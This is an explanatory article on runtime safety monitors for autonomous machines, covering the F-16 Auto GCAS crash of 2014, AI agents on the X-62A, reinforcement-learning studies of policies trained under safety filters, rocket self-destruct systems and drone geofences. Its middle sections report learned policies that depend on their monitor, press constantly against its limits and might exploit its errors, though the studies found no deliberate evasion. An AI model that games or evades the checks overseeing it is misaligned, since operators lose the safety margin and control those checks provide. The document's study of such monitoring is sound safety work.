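The landing exclusion applied in a crash on 1 December 2014, within three months of the system's fielding. Two F-16s on a combat mission from a base in the Middle East had to turn back before dawn because one had a faulty landing-gear door. The pilot of the other, an instructor with almost 600 hours in the F-16, lowered his landing gear more than two minutes before the crash. The night was extremely dark, with almost no visible horizon. During the last 32 seconds he descended about 1,300 feet without noticing, and he hit the ground 9.5 nautical miles short of the runway.

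The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this crash found that every ground-avoidance system was working normally. Lowering the gear handle had disabled Auto GCAS, as designed. It had also disabled two other ground-warning functions and the spoken "altitude" call, which left the pilot with a small flashing "AL 2000" in the corner of his head-up display.

The board named the pilot's unrecognised descent as the cause. It also found that his earlier decision to descend below the minimum safe altitude had made matters worse by leaving him less time to notice. The investigators explained that the inner ear senses changes in speed but not steady motion. After a long, even descent, levelling off feels like climbing, and a pilot who isn't watching his instruments may push the nose down again. This pilot was busy finding his course and supervising his wingman.

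The pilot pulled up at 4g in the final second. The aircraft was sinking at about 37 feet per second, and a 4g pull stops that descent in less than half a second once the force has built up. Pulling up a second or two earlier would probably have saved him. A working Auto GCAS might well have started the pull that early, so the fault lay in the conditions for switching it off rather than in the manoeuvre.

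The system has to make some exception for landing, because a landing aircraft flies towards the ground on purpose and its predicted path meets the terrain just as it would in a crash. The designers used the gear handle as a sign of whether the pilot intended to land. In this case the pilot did intend to land, but not where the aircraft was heading. The designers could have kept the system on until the aircraft was close to a runway, but that would have required another database and added more ways to trigger a false alarm near the ground.

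### Why the ground is an easy hazard to monitor

Away from the runway, Auto GCAS has an unusually simple job. The harm depends on one quantity, the aircraft's height above the terrain, and nobody disputes that it should stay above zero. The terrain can be surveyed years in advance because it stays in place. A false GPS position could place the aircraft on the wrong part of the map, but the terrain does not adapt to the software as an enemy would.

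The escape manoeuvre is a climb, which leads away from the ground almost everywhere and usually into empty sky. It works whether the pilot has fainted or misread the horizon, so the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause.

The fallback also needs to fly the aircraft for only a short time. In the 2018 crash, the Thunderbirds pilot was moving the controls again about five seconds after he blacked out, roughly one second before impact. If the aircraft had been climbing, he would soon have been able to fly it again. An aircraft flown by a learned policy lacks this advantage, because after each rescue the monitor returns control to the same policy that flew it towards the ground.

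## What learned policies do under a monitor

In December 2022, AI agents first flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Engineers can load new control software onto the aircraft between flights. The agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aims to build trust in autonomous air combat.

The programme began with simulated dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one team's entry, which had several policies trained for different parts of a fight and a system above them that chose which one should fly. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy's weights to increase the numerical reward it receives for the actions it tries. Teams had less freedom with the real aircraft. According to *Training Environment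 for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, the programme fixed the task, the training method, what an agent could observe and which commands it could give.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 X-62A flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that agents from four companies took part. In 2023 the X-62A fought its first practice dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công*, a Vietnamese news report, says the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h. If they were flying head-on at that speed, they would close the gap in 1.1 seconds.

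According to the same report, the agents had to stay inside a set block of airspace, and test pilots on board could switch them off and take over at any time. A second is very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so the rules on how close the aircraft could get probably mattered as much as the pilots' ability to take over. I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. These figures don't show how often a pilot had to step in.

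### Limits and sensors on the X-62A since 2024

In September 2024, the Test Pilot School flight-tested a monitor on the X-62A. The monitor blends the pilot's commands with those of a fallback maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the monitor had to keep the load between 0.2 and 4g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands after a short delay.

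In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot. A pilot ordered to break a limit is a good stand-in for a reckless policy, but can't rehearse the attempt millions of times, as a policy does in training. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a detailed simulation of the X-62A in which a monitor supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network stayed within its limits only after the researchers tuned the monitor, which they had designed on a simpler model of the aircraft.

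The test pilot complained in the 2025 paper that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and met no uncooperative opponents. Flights in April 2026 addressed the lack of sensors. An agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet, making 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). That same month, the school tested new safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). In February, Lockheed had announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). By July, the Air Force had also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests on other modified F-16s, according to Stassis's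 *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026).

### Training with the monitor switched on

Engineers can train a policy under a monitor if it will operate under one. The monitor then prevents accidents during training, which matters when training uses a real machine. But the policy's reward depends on what happens after the monitor corrects its commands, so training may never expose the policy to the consequences of its original commands.

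In the most thorough study of this problem, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on simulated tasks and tested each with the monitor on and off. They called an agent dependent if it needed the monitor to behave safely and successfully.

In the main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another one. It has to come within 20 metres at a relative speed below 0.2 m/s, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The monitor enforces a speed limit that tightens with the distance $d$ in metres:

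$$v_{\text{limit}} = 0.2 + 0.00205\,d \ \text{ m/s}$$

This gives 0.46 m/s at 125 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so the agent still has to do the final slowing itself.

The researchers compared Simplex monitors, which switch to a fallback, with filters, which trim the command. Each type came in one version with a recoverable set worked out in advance and another that simulated the fallback at every step. Some agents also paid a small penalty whenever the monitor intervened. For each combination, the researchers trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested each one 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without. These are the shares of runs that ended in a successful docking in the two-dimensional version of the task:

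| Monitor used in training | No penalty, monitor on | No penalty, monitor off | Penalty, monitor on | Penalty, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, set worked out in advance | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Simplex, simulated fallback | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Filter, set worked out in advance | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Filter, simulated fallback | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

Agents trained without a penalty under three of the four monitors failed in most runs once the monitor was off. Agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty docked in only 20 to 47% of their unmonitored runs. The monitored agents had mostly never learned to dock reliably, rather than losing the skill because of the monitor, but this was not apparent while the monitor was on.

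The 83% in the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because with the monitor off those agents broke the speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. They still docked, so checking only for arrival would have missed their dependence on the monitor.

Penalties helped, though unevenly. Penalised agents trained under the Simplex monitor in the top row broke the speed limit only about once per run when they flew without it. Those trained under the filters docked far more often than unpenalised agents but still broke the limit in about 150 steps per run. With the simulated-fallback Simplex monitor, the penalty made agents less dependent on the monitor but also less successful while it was on. In three dimensions, the same monitor and penalty produced agents that did about equally well with the monitor (89%) and without it (92%).

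Hamilton and colleagues suggest that Simplex works better for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more. Chance also played a large part in whether an agent became dependent on its monitor, since results varied among agents that differed only in their random starting point. Engineers therefore have to test each finished policy without its monitor.

All these figures come from agents trained with PPO. Agents trained with SAC, the other algorithm, almost never learned to dock, so their results show little about dependence.

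A badly matched monitor can also ruin a policy that works well without it. In the three-dimensional task, some agents trained without a monitor but with a penalty for speeding. They docked in 80% of runs without a monitor, but in only 3% with the simulated-fallback filter, which intervened at every step.

### Learning from rejected commands

Two years earlier, Phan, Grosu and colleagues had found an even starker effect of penalties in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They trained policies to balance a pendulum under a Simplex monitor. One group learned only from commands the monitor approved or substituted for bad ones. The other group kept its rejected commands as training examples, each with a large penalty. They then ran each policy from 1,000 starting positions. The first group's policies gave an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised policies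 never did so in 500 steps.

A policy trained only on corrected commands gets no examples of what to avoid. Hamilton and colleagues tried a similar method in the docking task, recording the monitor's command as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3% of runs, even with the monitor on.

The Neural Simplex Architecture also continues training the policy after deployment. When the monitor switches control to the fallback, the policy keeps generating commands, but the system simulates their effects without executing them. It penalises commands that would have led to unrecoverable states and updates the policy. Control returns to the policy once it is safe.

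Phan and colleagues used a monitor's interventions to retrain a policy that steered a simulated rover to a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened 456 times in 10,000 runs, which gave the policy about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the original and retrained policies from 1,000 starting points without the monitor's protection. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations in which the rover had got into trouble.

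Their other case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, since the controller cannot reverse an overdose. The initial policy, which the researchers had deliberately undertrained, gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 tests, while the retrained policy did so in none.

When a machine beyond human reach retrains its policy during a mission, the policy is no longer the one that engineers tested beforehand. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the monitor and the fallback, which stay the same. But any earlier test of how the policy behaves without its monitor is out of date after the first update.

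### Should the policy be able to do without its monitor?

Recent research disagrees about whether a policy's dependence on a filter is a fault. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want a policy that can work without one. In their main test, a simulated robot had to cross a field of obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a filter but no penalty succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter and 38.7% without it, which is worse than the 51.4% for a policy that had never had a filter. A policy trained with both a filter and a penalty succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter and 92.7% without it.

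The penalty accounted for most of the result, since a policy trained with a penalty and no filter reached 91.9%. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training, though it also helped when Yang and colleagues disturbed the robot's movements at random. They then had a humanoid robot walk around obstacles and climb stairs without the filter, which they wanted to leave out because noisy estimates of the robot's state make it hard to use on real hardware.

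Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue instead that engineers should train with a filter and never remove it. They prove that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter blocks a command only if the command would take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable set. Such a filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes unsafe ones safe, so the best result under the filter is also the best that any safe policy could achieve.

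In tests with a simulated car, a filter that simulated the fallback allowed no violations during training. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than training without a filter. The proof covers only a perfect filter, so it does not apply to the second.

Two papers follow the same approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game under the filter they will later use, so that they learn strategies that don't trigger it needlessly. *FAITH* (2026) gives the policy no reward or penalty for safety and leaves safety entirely to a learned filter. Some evidence also suggests that a policy's reliance on the filter can fade during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car's policy early in training and much smaller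 ones later, though this doesn't prove that the policy could stay safe without the filter.

Which side is right depends on whether the filter will always be running. Suppose a fault disables it on one trip in 100. With the success rates from *CBF-RL*, the policy trained without a penalty would fail on 1.8% of all trips, and the one trained with a penalty on 1.1%. A third of the first policy's failures would come from the 1% of trips without a filter. Monitors can be off when they are needed, as Auto GCAS was in the F-16 crash of December 2014. For a machine that nobody can take over, it seems best to train with both a filter and a penalty, and to keep the filter running in operation.

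### Travelling at the monitor's threshold

A policy can constantly press against a monitor's limit even if the monitor never fails, as the docking agents did. Agents trained without a penalty, under the filter with a set worked out in advance, averaged 327 one-second steps per run, and the filter corrected them in 288 of those. A spacecraft that started 125 metres away and flew exactly at the speed limit would reach the docking zone in about 310 seconds, so these agents were travelling at or near the limit almost the whole way.

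The agents hurried, even though the task offered no bonus for speed, because the training algorithm discounted later rewards. A reward 100 steps further off counted for only about a third as much. The penalty for interventions was too small to stop them. Penalised agents under the same filter still triggered it in 199 of 512 steps, which lowered their score by 0.2 points in a run where a successful docking earned over two.

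Filters can intervene often even on a careful policy, because they begin to trim commands well before a limit. The same filter intervened 135 times per run on agents that broke the speed limit only about once when they flew without it. A learned policy can also leave most of the control to the monitor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a pendulum task with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps and a conventional controller did most of the balancing.

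A policy that pushes against a limit uses up the safety margin. Suppose a car slides off a bend above 21 m/s. To leave a margin, the monitor brakes whenever the speed sensor reads more than 20 m/s. The policy earns reward for distance covered, and in training the simulator gives it the exact speed. It learns to drive at 20 m/s, the fastest speed the monitor allows, which is safe in the simulator.

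On the road, the sensor has an error that stays constant during a trip and varies between trips, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the policy holds the reading at $r$, the car slides when the true speed is more than $21 - r$ above the reading:

| Reading the policy holds | Error needed to slide | Chance per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 3 m/s (6 standard deviations) | 1 in 1 billion |
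| 19 m/s | 2 m/s (4 standard deviations) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 20 m/s | 1 m/s (2 standard deviations) | 1 in 44 |

The monitor, the sensor and the bend are the same in every row, and the monitor never intervenes. By driving 11% faster, the policy has turned a negligible risk into a serious one. Real sensor errors rarely follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, so the figure of a billion is unrealistic, but the risk would still rise steeply towards the threshold.

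A monitor's good record with human pilots may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform with a learned policy. Auto GCAS seldom has to act because pilots stay well away from the ground when they can, whereas the docking agents needed correction almost every second. To keep the system safe with such a policy, designers have to set the margin as if the machine will always be at the threshold.

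### No sign of deliberate evasion

A policy's dependence on the monitor appears when the monitor is off, whereas pressure against the boundary appears while the monitor is on and working. A policy would be deliberately evading the monitor if it used information about the monitor to do something the monitor is meant to prevent. In experiments, docking agents and robots among obstacles clearly showed dependence, and the docking agents also pressed against the boundary. No evasion was reported in any of the experiments described here.

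The experiments were unlikely to produce a policy that learned to exploit its monitor's errors. The docking agents were small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and received only their position and velocity as inputs. The monitor had the exact state from the simulator and a correct model of how the spacecraft moved, so there were few errors to exploit. The learned filter in the car experiments did make errors, and the car sometimes broke its limits as a result. But a count of violations doesn't show whether the policy encountered the filter's errors by chance or had learned to seek them out.

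These results are weak evidence about how a capable policy with richer inputs would behave. Penalties also have an ambiguous effect, because they reward a policy for not triggering the monitor, which is the same as rewarding safety only if the monitor detects every danger.

### Why a monitor of perception is harder to build

The simulated monitors for docking and driving only had to check whether a movement was safe, because the simulator supplied the position of everything. When a neural network estimates the machine's position from camera images, something must also check that estimate. Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance for a network of this kind, which taxis an aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* lists neural-network taxiing among the method's successes.

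Checking the movement of a taxiing aircraft is simple. If the taxiway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline and the aircraft is $y$ metres off it, the monitor needs to keep $10 - |y|$ above zero, with some room for the wheels. But if $y$ comes from the network, any error in the network's estimate also affects the monitor's check. If the network mistakes the edge marking for the centreline, the monitor will calculate the full 10-metre margin for an aircraft on the edge.

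Engineers have several ways to check such an estimate, each with its own blind spot:

- **A separate position source.** Satellite navigation can reveal a large disagreement with the camera. It can't confirm the camera's estimate more precisely than its own error, which may be several metres.
- **A check for unfamiliar images.** Software can measure how far an image differs from those in training, and so detect fog or a dirty lens. But the network may misread a familiar scene, or read an unfamiliar one correctly.
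- **A check against physics.** An aircraft can't jump three metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a sudden change in the estimate means an error. An estimate that is wrong by the same amount all the time passes this test.

Rare errors also make false alarms hard to avoid. If a network badly misreads one image in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but wrongly rejects 1% of good images, the monitor will raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 images, ten of them false. At ten images per second, that is a false alarm every ten seconds, so an aircraft that stopped for each one would make little progress.

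The monitor could wait for five bad images in a row before acting. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but successive images are nearly identical, so a patch of glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next four. Waiting also delays the monitor's response by half a second, during which an aircraft moving at 10 m/s rolls five metres. On a taxiway, the aircraft can at least stop while someone finds out what went wrong.

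## Rockets that decide to destroy themselves

A rocket under power can't stop when its monitor raises an alarm, as an aircraft on a taxiway can, so its last resort is to tear open its propellant tanks with explosive charges. For most of the space age, a person on the ground decided whether to fire the charges. Since 2017, an onboard computer has made that decision on a growing number of launches. This is probably the clearest case of an onboard rule replacing a human overseer.

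### The officer and the radio link

The range safety officer was the person who could destroy a rocket. A range is a launch site and the area it tracks. As Bull and Lanzi describe in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* (2008), radars followed the rocket and computers in a control centre processed the signals. If the rocket strayed, the officer sent a destruct command through a high-powered transmitter to receivers on board.

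Radar and radio need a clear line of sight, so a rocket that flew beyond the horizon needed more stations along its route, often in remote places. Bull and Lanzi put the average range cost at about $500,000 for each attempt to launch an Atlas or Delta rocket, plus $200,000 for testing the termination and tracking equipment. The radio link could also fail, because regulators had made the US military move its termination radios to a band that included powerful radars. These radars sometimes blocked commands, though never when a rocket needed to be destroyed.

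Officers also took longer to decide than an onboard computer, which needs milliseconds. Brian Hall of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told the magazine Aerospace America in 2023 that a person typically needs three to five seconds.

### A separate computer with its own rules

An autonomous flight termination system tracks the rocket, determines whether to end its flight and issues the command, all from on board. It works like a Simplex monitor, except that its fallback ends the flight. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019), the agency's unit weighs less than three pounds.

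Bull and Lanzi's team designed a system with up to four processors in two separate housings. The processors have their own batteries and do not depend on the computer that steers the rocket, so a guidance fault cannot disable them. They get the rocket's position from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. The exhaust plume or a jammer can interrupt the satellite signal but not the inertial sensors. The inertial sensors drift over time, and the satellite signal corrects them. Each processor also compares the sensors and rejects any whose readings differ from those of the main group.

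Safety staff write the mission rules in a file that people can read, and load it before launch. The rules come in four types:

- **Boundary rules** test whether the rocket, or the point where it would fall, is inside a closed line on the map.
- **Gate rules** test whether it has crossed a particular line.
- **Threshold rules** test a measurement or event, such as whether a stage has ignited.
- **Data-loss rules** limit how long the rocket may fly without valid navigation data.

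Some of an officer's judgement is hard to express this way. Range plans usually let the officer end a flight for "obvious erratic flight". For a test on a SpaceX Falcon 1 in March 2007, the team approximated this judgement with several rules, including a gate that moved during the flight. The rocket failed to reach orbit. The moving gate detected the failure, and both processors, which were not connected to any explosives, issued the destruct command.

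In an earlier test, a small research rocket carried one processor with ordinary rules and another with rules that a normal flight would break. One of the latter rules protected an imaginary island, and another required a third stage to ignite, although the rocket had only two. The second processor issued all three destruct commands the team expected, and the first issued none.

### One decision, step by step

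The predicted impact point is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, a rocket at height $h$ with upward speed $v_z$ reaches the ground after

$$t = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is $v_x$, it lands a distance $v_x t$ ahead.

A rocket 30 km up, climbing at 700 m/s and moving out to sea at 800 m/s, would land 142 km ahead about 177 seconds after losing thrust. If an engine nozzle jams and accelerates the rocket sideways at 10 m/s², the impact point moves about 1.8 km to the side every second. After two seconds the rocket is only 20 metres off course, but its impact point has shifted by more than 3.5 km. A rule that checked only the rocket's position would react far too late.

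If a boundary runs 15 km to the side of the planned path, the decision unfolds as follows:

1. After a little over eight seconds, the predicted impact point crosses the boundary. Each processor finds that the rocket has broken the rule.
2. Each processor starts a timer, because a single bad reading must not destroy a rocket.
3. When the timer passes a set value, say 0.3 seconds, the processor sends an "arm" signal. At 0.5 seconds it sends "fire".
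4. Voting circuits compare the signals. If there are three processors and two must agree, one dead processor cannot prevent the destruction and one faulty processor cannot cause it.
5. The charges fire and rupture the tanks.

During that half second, the impact point moves another 0.9 km. Safety staff have to allow for this and for scattered debris when they draw the boundary. An officer who took three to five seconds would need a further 5 to 9 km. NASA accordingly lists wider flight boundaries among the benefits of removing the officer.

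When a rocket returns inside the boundary, Bull and Lanzi's timer counts down rather than resetting. A rocket that strays for 0.4 seconds, returns for 0.2 and strays again triggers the charges during its second excursion. If the timer reset on each return, it might never reach 0.5 seconds for a rocket that weaves back and forth across the boundary.

Voting among the processors protects against broken hardware but not against a badly chosen boundary, because processors that load the same rules will all make the same mistake.

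### When navigation data are lost

Without valid navigation data, the processors cannot calculate an impact point. Most interruptions in the data are probably brief, so destroying a rocket at the first one would waste many good rockets, but waiting indefinitely could let a stray rocket reach a town.

The delay therefore depends on how much harm the rocket could do in the meantime. The 2010 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations defined the limit for when the safety crew loses tracking data. It was the shortest time under thrust in which a rocket could go from normal flight to a state where its debris could hit a protected area. The same reasoning is behind Bull and Lanzi's onboard rule, where the allowance is called "green time".

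In the example above, suppose the data stop while the rocket is on course, and the rocket can turn with an acceleration of at most 10 m/s². If its impact point is 15 km from the boundary, that point could reach the boundary in about eight seconds, so the system can wait no longer than that for the data to return. It can wait about half a minute if the distance is 60 km, and less than three seconds if it is 5 km. This time also has to cover arming and firing the charges. If valid data return before the time runs out, the flight continues.

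The limit no longer applies once the rocket reaches orbit or none of its debris can reach a protected area. A false satellite signal is harder to handle than a missing one, because the system can mistake it for valid data unless it conflicts with the inertial sensor readings.

### From trial flights to routine use

SpaceX flew several versions of its system while officers remained in charge, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*. Herman reports in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the first launch to rely on it was a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station on 19 February 2017. NASA introduced its own unit in a similar way, and by 2019 it had flown on four of Rocket Lab's Electron rockets in shadow mode, making decisions it could not carry out. NASA gives the design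 to American companies for free. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports 46 agreements to share it.

The main gain has been that rockets can fly more often. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel whose company serves spaceports, told O'Callaghan that setting up the ground equipment for a different launch often took 72 hours. SpaceX was launching once or twice a week in 2023, so that much preparation for each launch would have taken up 43% to 86% of the week. Catledge doubted that SpaceX could keep up its pace without an onboard system, though reusable boosters surely helped too. Onboard units also make it easier to guard several vehicles at once, such as a booster flying back to land while the upper stage continues toward orbit.

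The savings are harder to establish because Herman's article, an Air Force announcement, promises lower costs for radars, software and training but gives no total. An Air Force official quoted in it said the full savings would come only when every customer used the system. Until then, a range presumably has to maintain its old equipment for customers that haven't switched.

NASA requires a reliability of 99.9% with 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row to demonstrate this by testing whole systems. The Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral had supported only about 3,500 launches by 2017, and presumably few of them ended in a destruct command. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from component tests and simulated flights.

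### Starship in April 2023 and afterwards

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with both stages for the first time. The rocket left its planned path, and its onboard system issued a destruct command. FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator's letter closing its accident review, records an "unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up. O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds.

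SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord and that denser air lower down had probably helped to break it apart. The monitor had triggered correctly, but the fallback was too weak for a rocket of that size. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. If the rocket in the earlier example had kept thrusting sideways for 40 seconds, its impact point would have moved more than 70 km, although a tumbling rocket doesn't push steadily in one direction.

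SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. Before allowing another launch, the FAA required the company to prove that it had carried out those that affected public safety. OPB's *A 'successful failure'* (2023) describes the second flight, that November, for which SpaceX had fitted larger charges. Mission control lost contact with the upper stage near the end of its engine burn, and the company said that the automated system had destroyed it. According to Griffin (2023), SpaceX called the command appropriate, given the available data on the rocket's performance. Onboard systems are meant to work when nobody on the ground can see what the rocket is doing, as happened here.

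In the latest case, in November 2026, a Starship booster also used a less drastic fallback, diverting away from its landing site. It was returning to its launch tower, where mechanical arms were to catch it, when it detected a guidance problem. *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch* reports that the booster diverted itself to an offshore landing zone, hovered and cut its engines. Its termination system then triggered just above the water. A booster that can still steer can move the explosion away from people and the launch site.

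### A sound rocket lost to a fault on the ground

Three months after the Falcon 9 flight, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron from New Zealand under the older arrangement. Four minutes into the flight, at 224 km, ground equipment lost contact with the rocket, and safety officials ended the flight, as their procedure required. Rocket Lab said in a statement carried by MSC NewsWire that the rocket was on course and working normally. The company's own receivers had data that confirmed this.

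NBR's *Rocket Lab reveals result of investigation into first test launch* (2017) traces the fault to a contractor who had not switched on forward error correction, which adds extra data to a transmission so the receiver can repair errors. As a result, the equipment reported the rocket in the wrong place. Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

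The officials applied much the same rule as an onboard unit that stops receiving data. But an onboard unit reads the rocket's position directly from sensors, so a faulty receiver in New Zealand would not have mattered. A wrong setting in a rules file could still do similar damage, and nobody could correct it during the flight.

People can also choose not to destroy a dangerous rocket. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course at lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system but that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Leaving the decision to a computer might not have changed the outcome, because the same authorities would have written its rules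 and could have programmed it not to destroy the rocket there.

Letting an off-course rocket keep flying sometimes turns out well. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction from French Guiana and passed over the town of Kourou, but it still delivered its two satellites to a lower orbit than planned. Under a strict boundary rule, the rocket might have been destroyed over the town.

### What people still do

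The onboard system takes over the decision whether to destroy the rocket, which has to be made within a few seconds. Before launch, safety staff write the rules, test the unit and check that it has loaded the right file. They also clear ships and aircraft from the area and decide whether the weather permits a launch. After the flight, people review the data and investigate accidents. Howard Schindzielorz, an Air Force engineer quoted by Herman, said the system shifts work to the period before launch.

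Responsibility also stays with people. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force unit that oversaw the 2017 Falcon 9 launch, recalled it as very tense. "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who approved it," he told O'Callaghan. After the Starship accident, the FAA, not the termination system, decided whether SpaceX could fly again, and it could withhold permission until the company had made its changes.

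### Why destruction is an acceptable fallback

A rocket without a crew can be sacrificed to protect the public. The explosion burns much of the fuel in the air, and the launch path usually lies over water or sparsely populated land. Destroying a rocket by mistake may cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars, including the cargo, but normally kills nobody, while failing to destroy one when necessary could kill many people. The fallback also needs no steering or working engine, so it remains available after almost any failure of the rocket itself.

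Destroying a rocket in flight creates debris. In March 2025, wreckage from another Starship streamed over Florida. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's latest Starship test flight ends with another explosion* (2025) reported that nobody yet knew whether the self-destruct system had fired. Aircraft have to avoid the debris whatever caused the break-up. ProPublica found that the first two Starship explosions of 2025 led the FAA to close airspace with little or no warning. One airliner with 283 people on board ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA's advice to launch companies, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), includes the principle that ending a flight should never increase the risk. Near a town or a busy air route, the safest choice may be to let the rocket fly for a few more seconds.

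Destruction is much harder to justify with astronauts on board. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles*, the agency has to add crew safety requirements and certify each crewed flight separately because developers originally intended the software for uncrewed rockets. A capsule needs time to get clear before the charges fire, but that delay also gives the stray rocket longer to travel. NASA's 2019 slides also include the option of using the unit only to advise the crew.

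## Geofences on drones, and what jamming and spoofing do to them

Most drones, unlike rockets, can stop or turn round, so a geofence can usually keep one out of a forbidden area without destroying the drone. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a set of NASA slides by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, breaks the job into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify a coming violation and act to avoid it. Its example of a failure is a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and reached Bergen Peak in Colorado, about 1,000 km away.

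The drone stores the fence as a list of map coordinates that form a polygon, often with a maximum height. Several times a second, the computer checks whether the drone's estimated position is inside. One method draws a straight line outwards from the position and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the position is inside. Another method calculates the net angle a person at that position would turn while watching someone walk once around the boundary, which is a full turn if the position is inside and zero if it is outside. Either method can fail in unusual cases, such as when the line passes exactly through a corner.

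The computer then calculates the distance to the nearest edge. It has to act while the drone still has room to stop, so every fence needs a buffer.

### How wide the buffer has to be

Suppose a drone flies straight at the fence at $v = 20$ m/s. The sensors, software and motors together take $\tau = 1$ s to respond, and the drone can brake at $a = 4$ m/s². If its estimated position may be wrong by up to $e$, the buffer is

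$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e = 20 + 50 + e = 70 \text{ m} + e.$$

With a position error of 5 m, the drone has to begin stopping 75 m from the fence. At half the speed, it needs less than 28 m.

An aeroplane-like drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. At 30 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius of its turn is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi} = \frac{30^2}{9.81 \times 0.577} \approx 160 \text{ m}.$$

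If the drone meets the fence head-on, it needs those 160 m to turn parallel to the fence, another 30 m for a one-second delay and a little more to roll into the bank. With a 10 m/s tailwind, it would travel about 250 m forward during the turn instead of 160 m. In a corridor less than 320 m wide, it has no room to turn back.

The position error $e$ matters most for a drone that often flies close to the fence, as it probably would under a learned policy rewarded for short routes.

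### Safeguard, a fence outside the autopilot

On many commercial drones, the geofence runs on the same processor as the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. NASA engineers designed Safeguard as a separate unit that works with whatever autopilot the drone has. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes it as a Simplex architecture.

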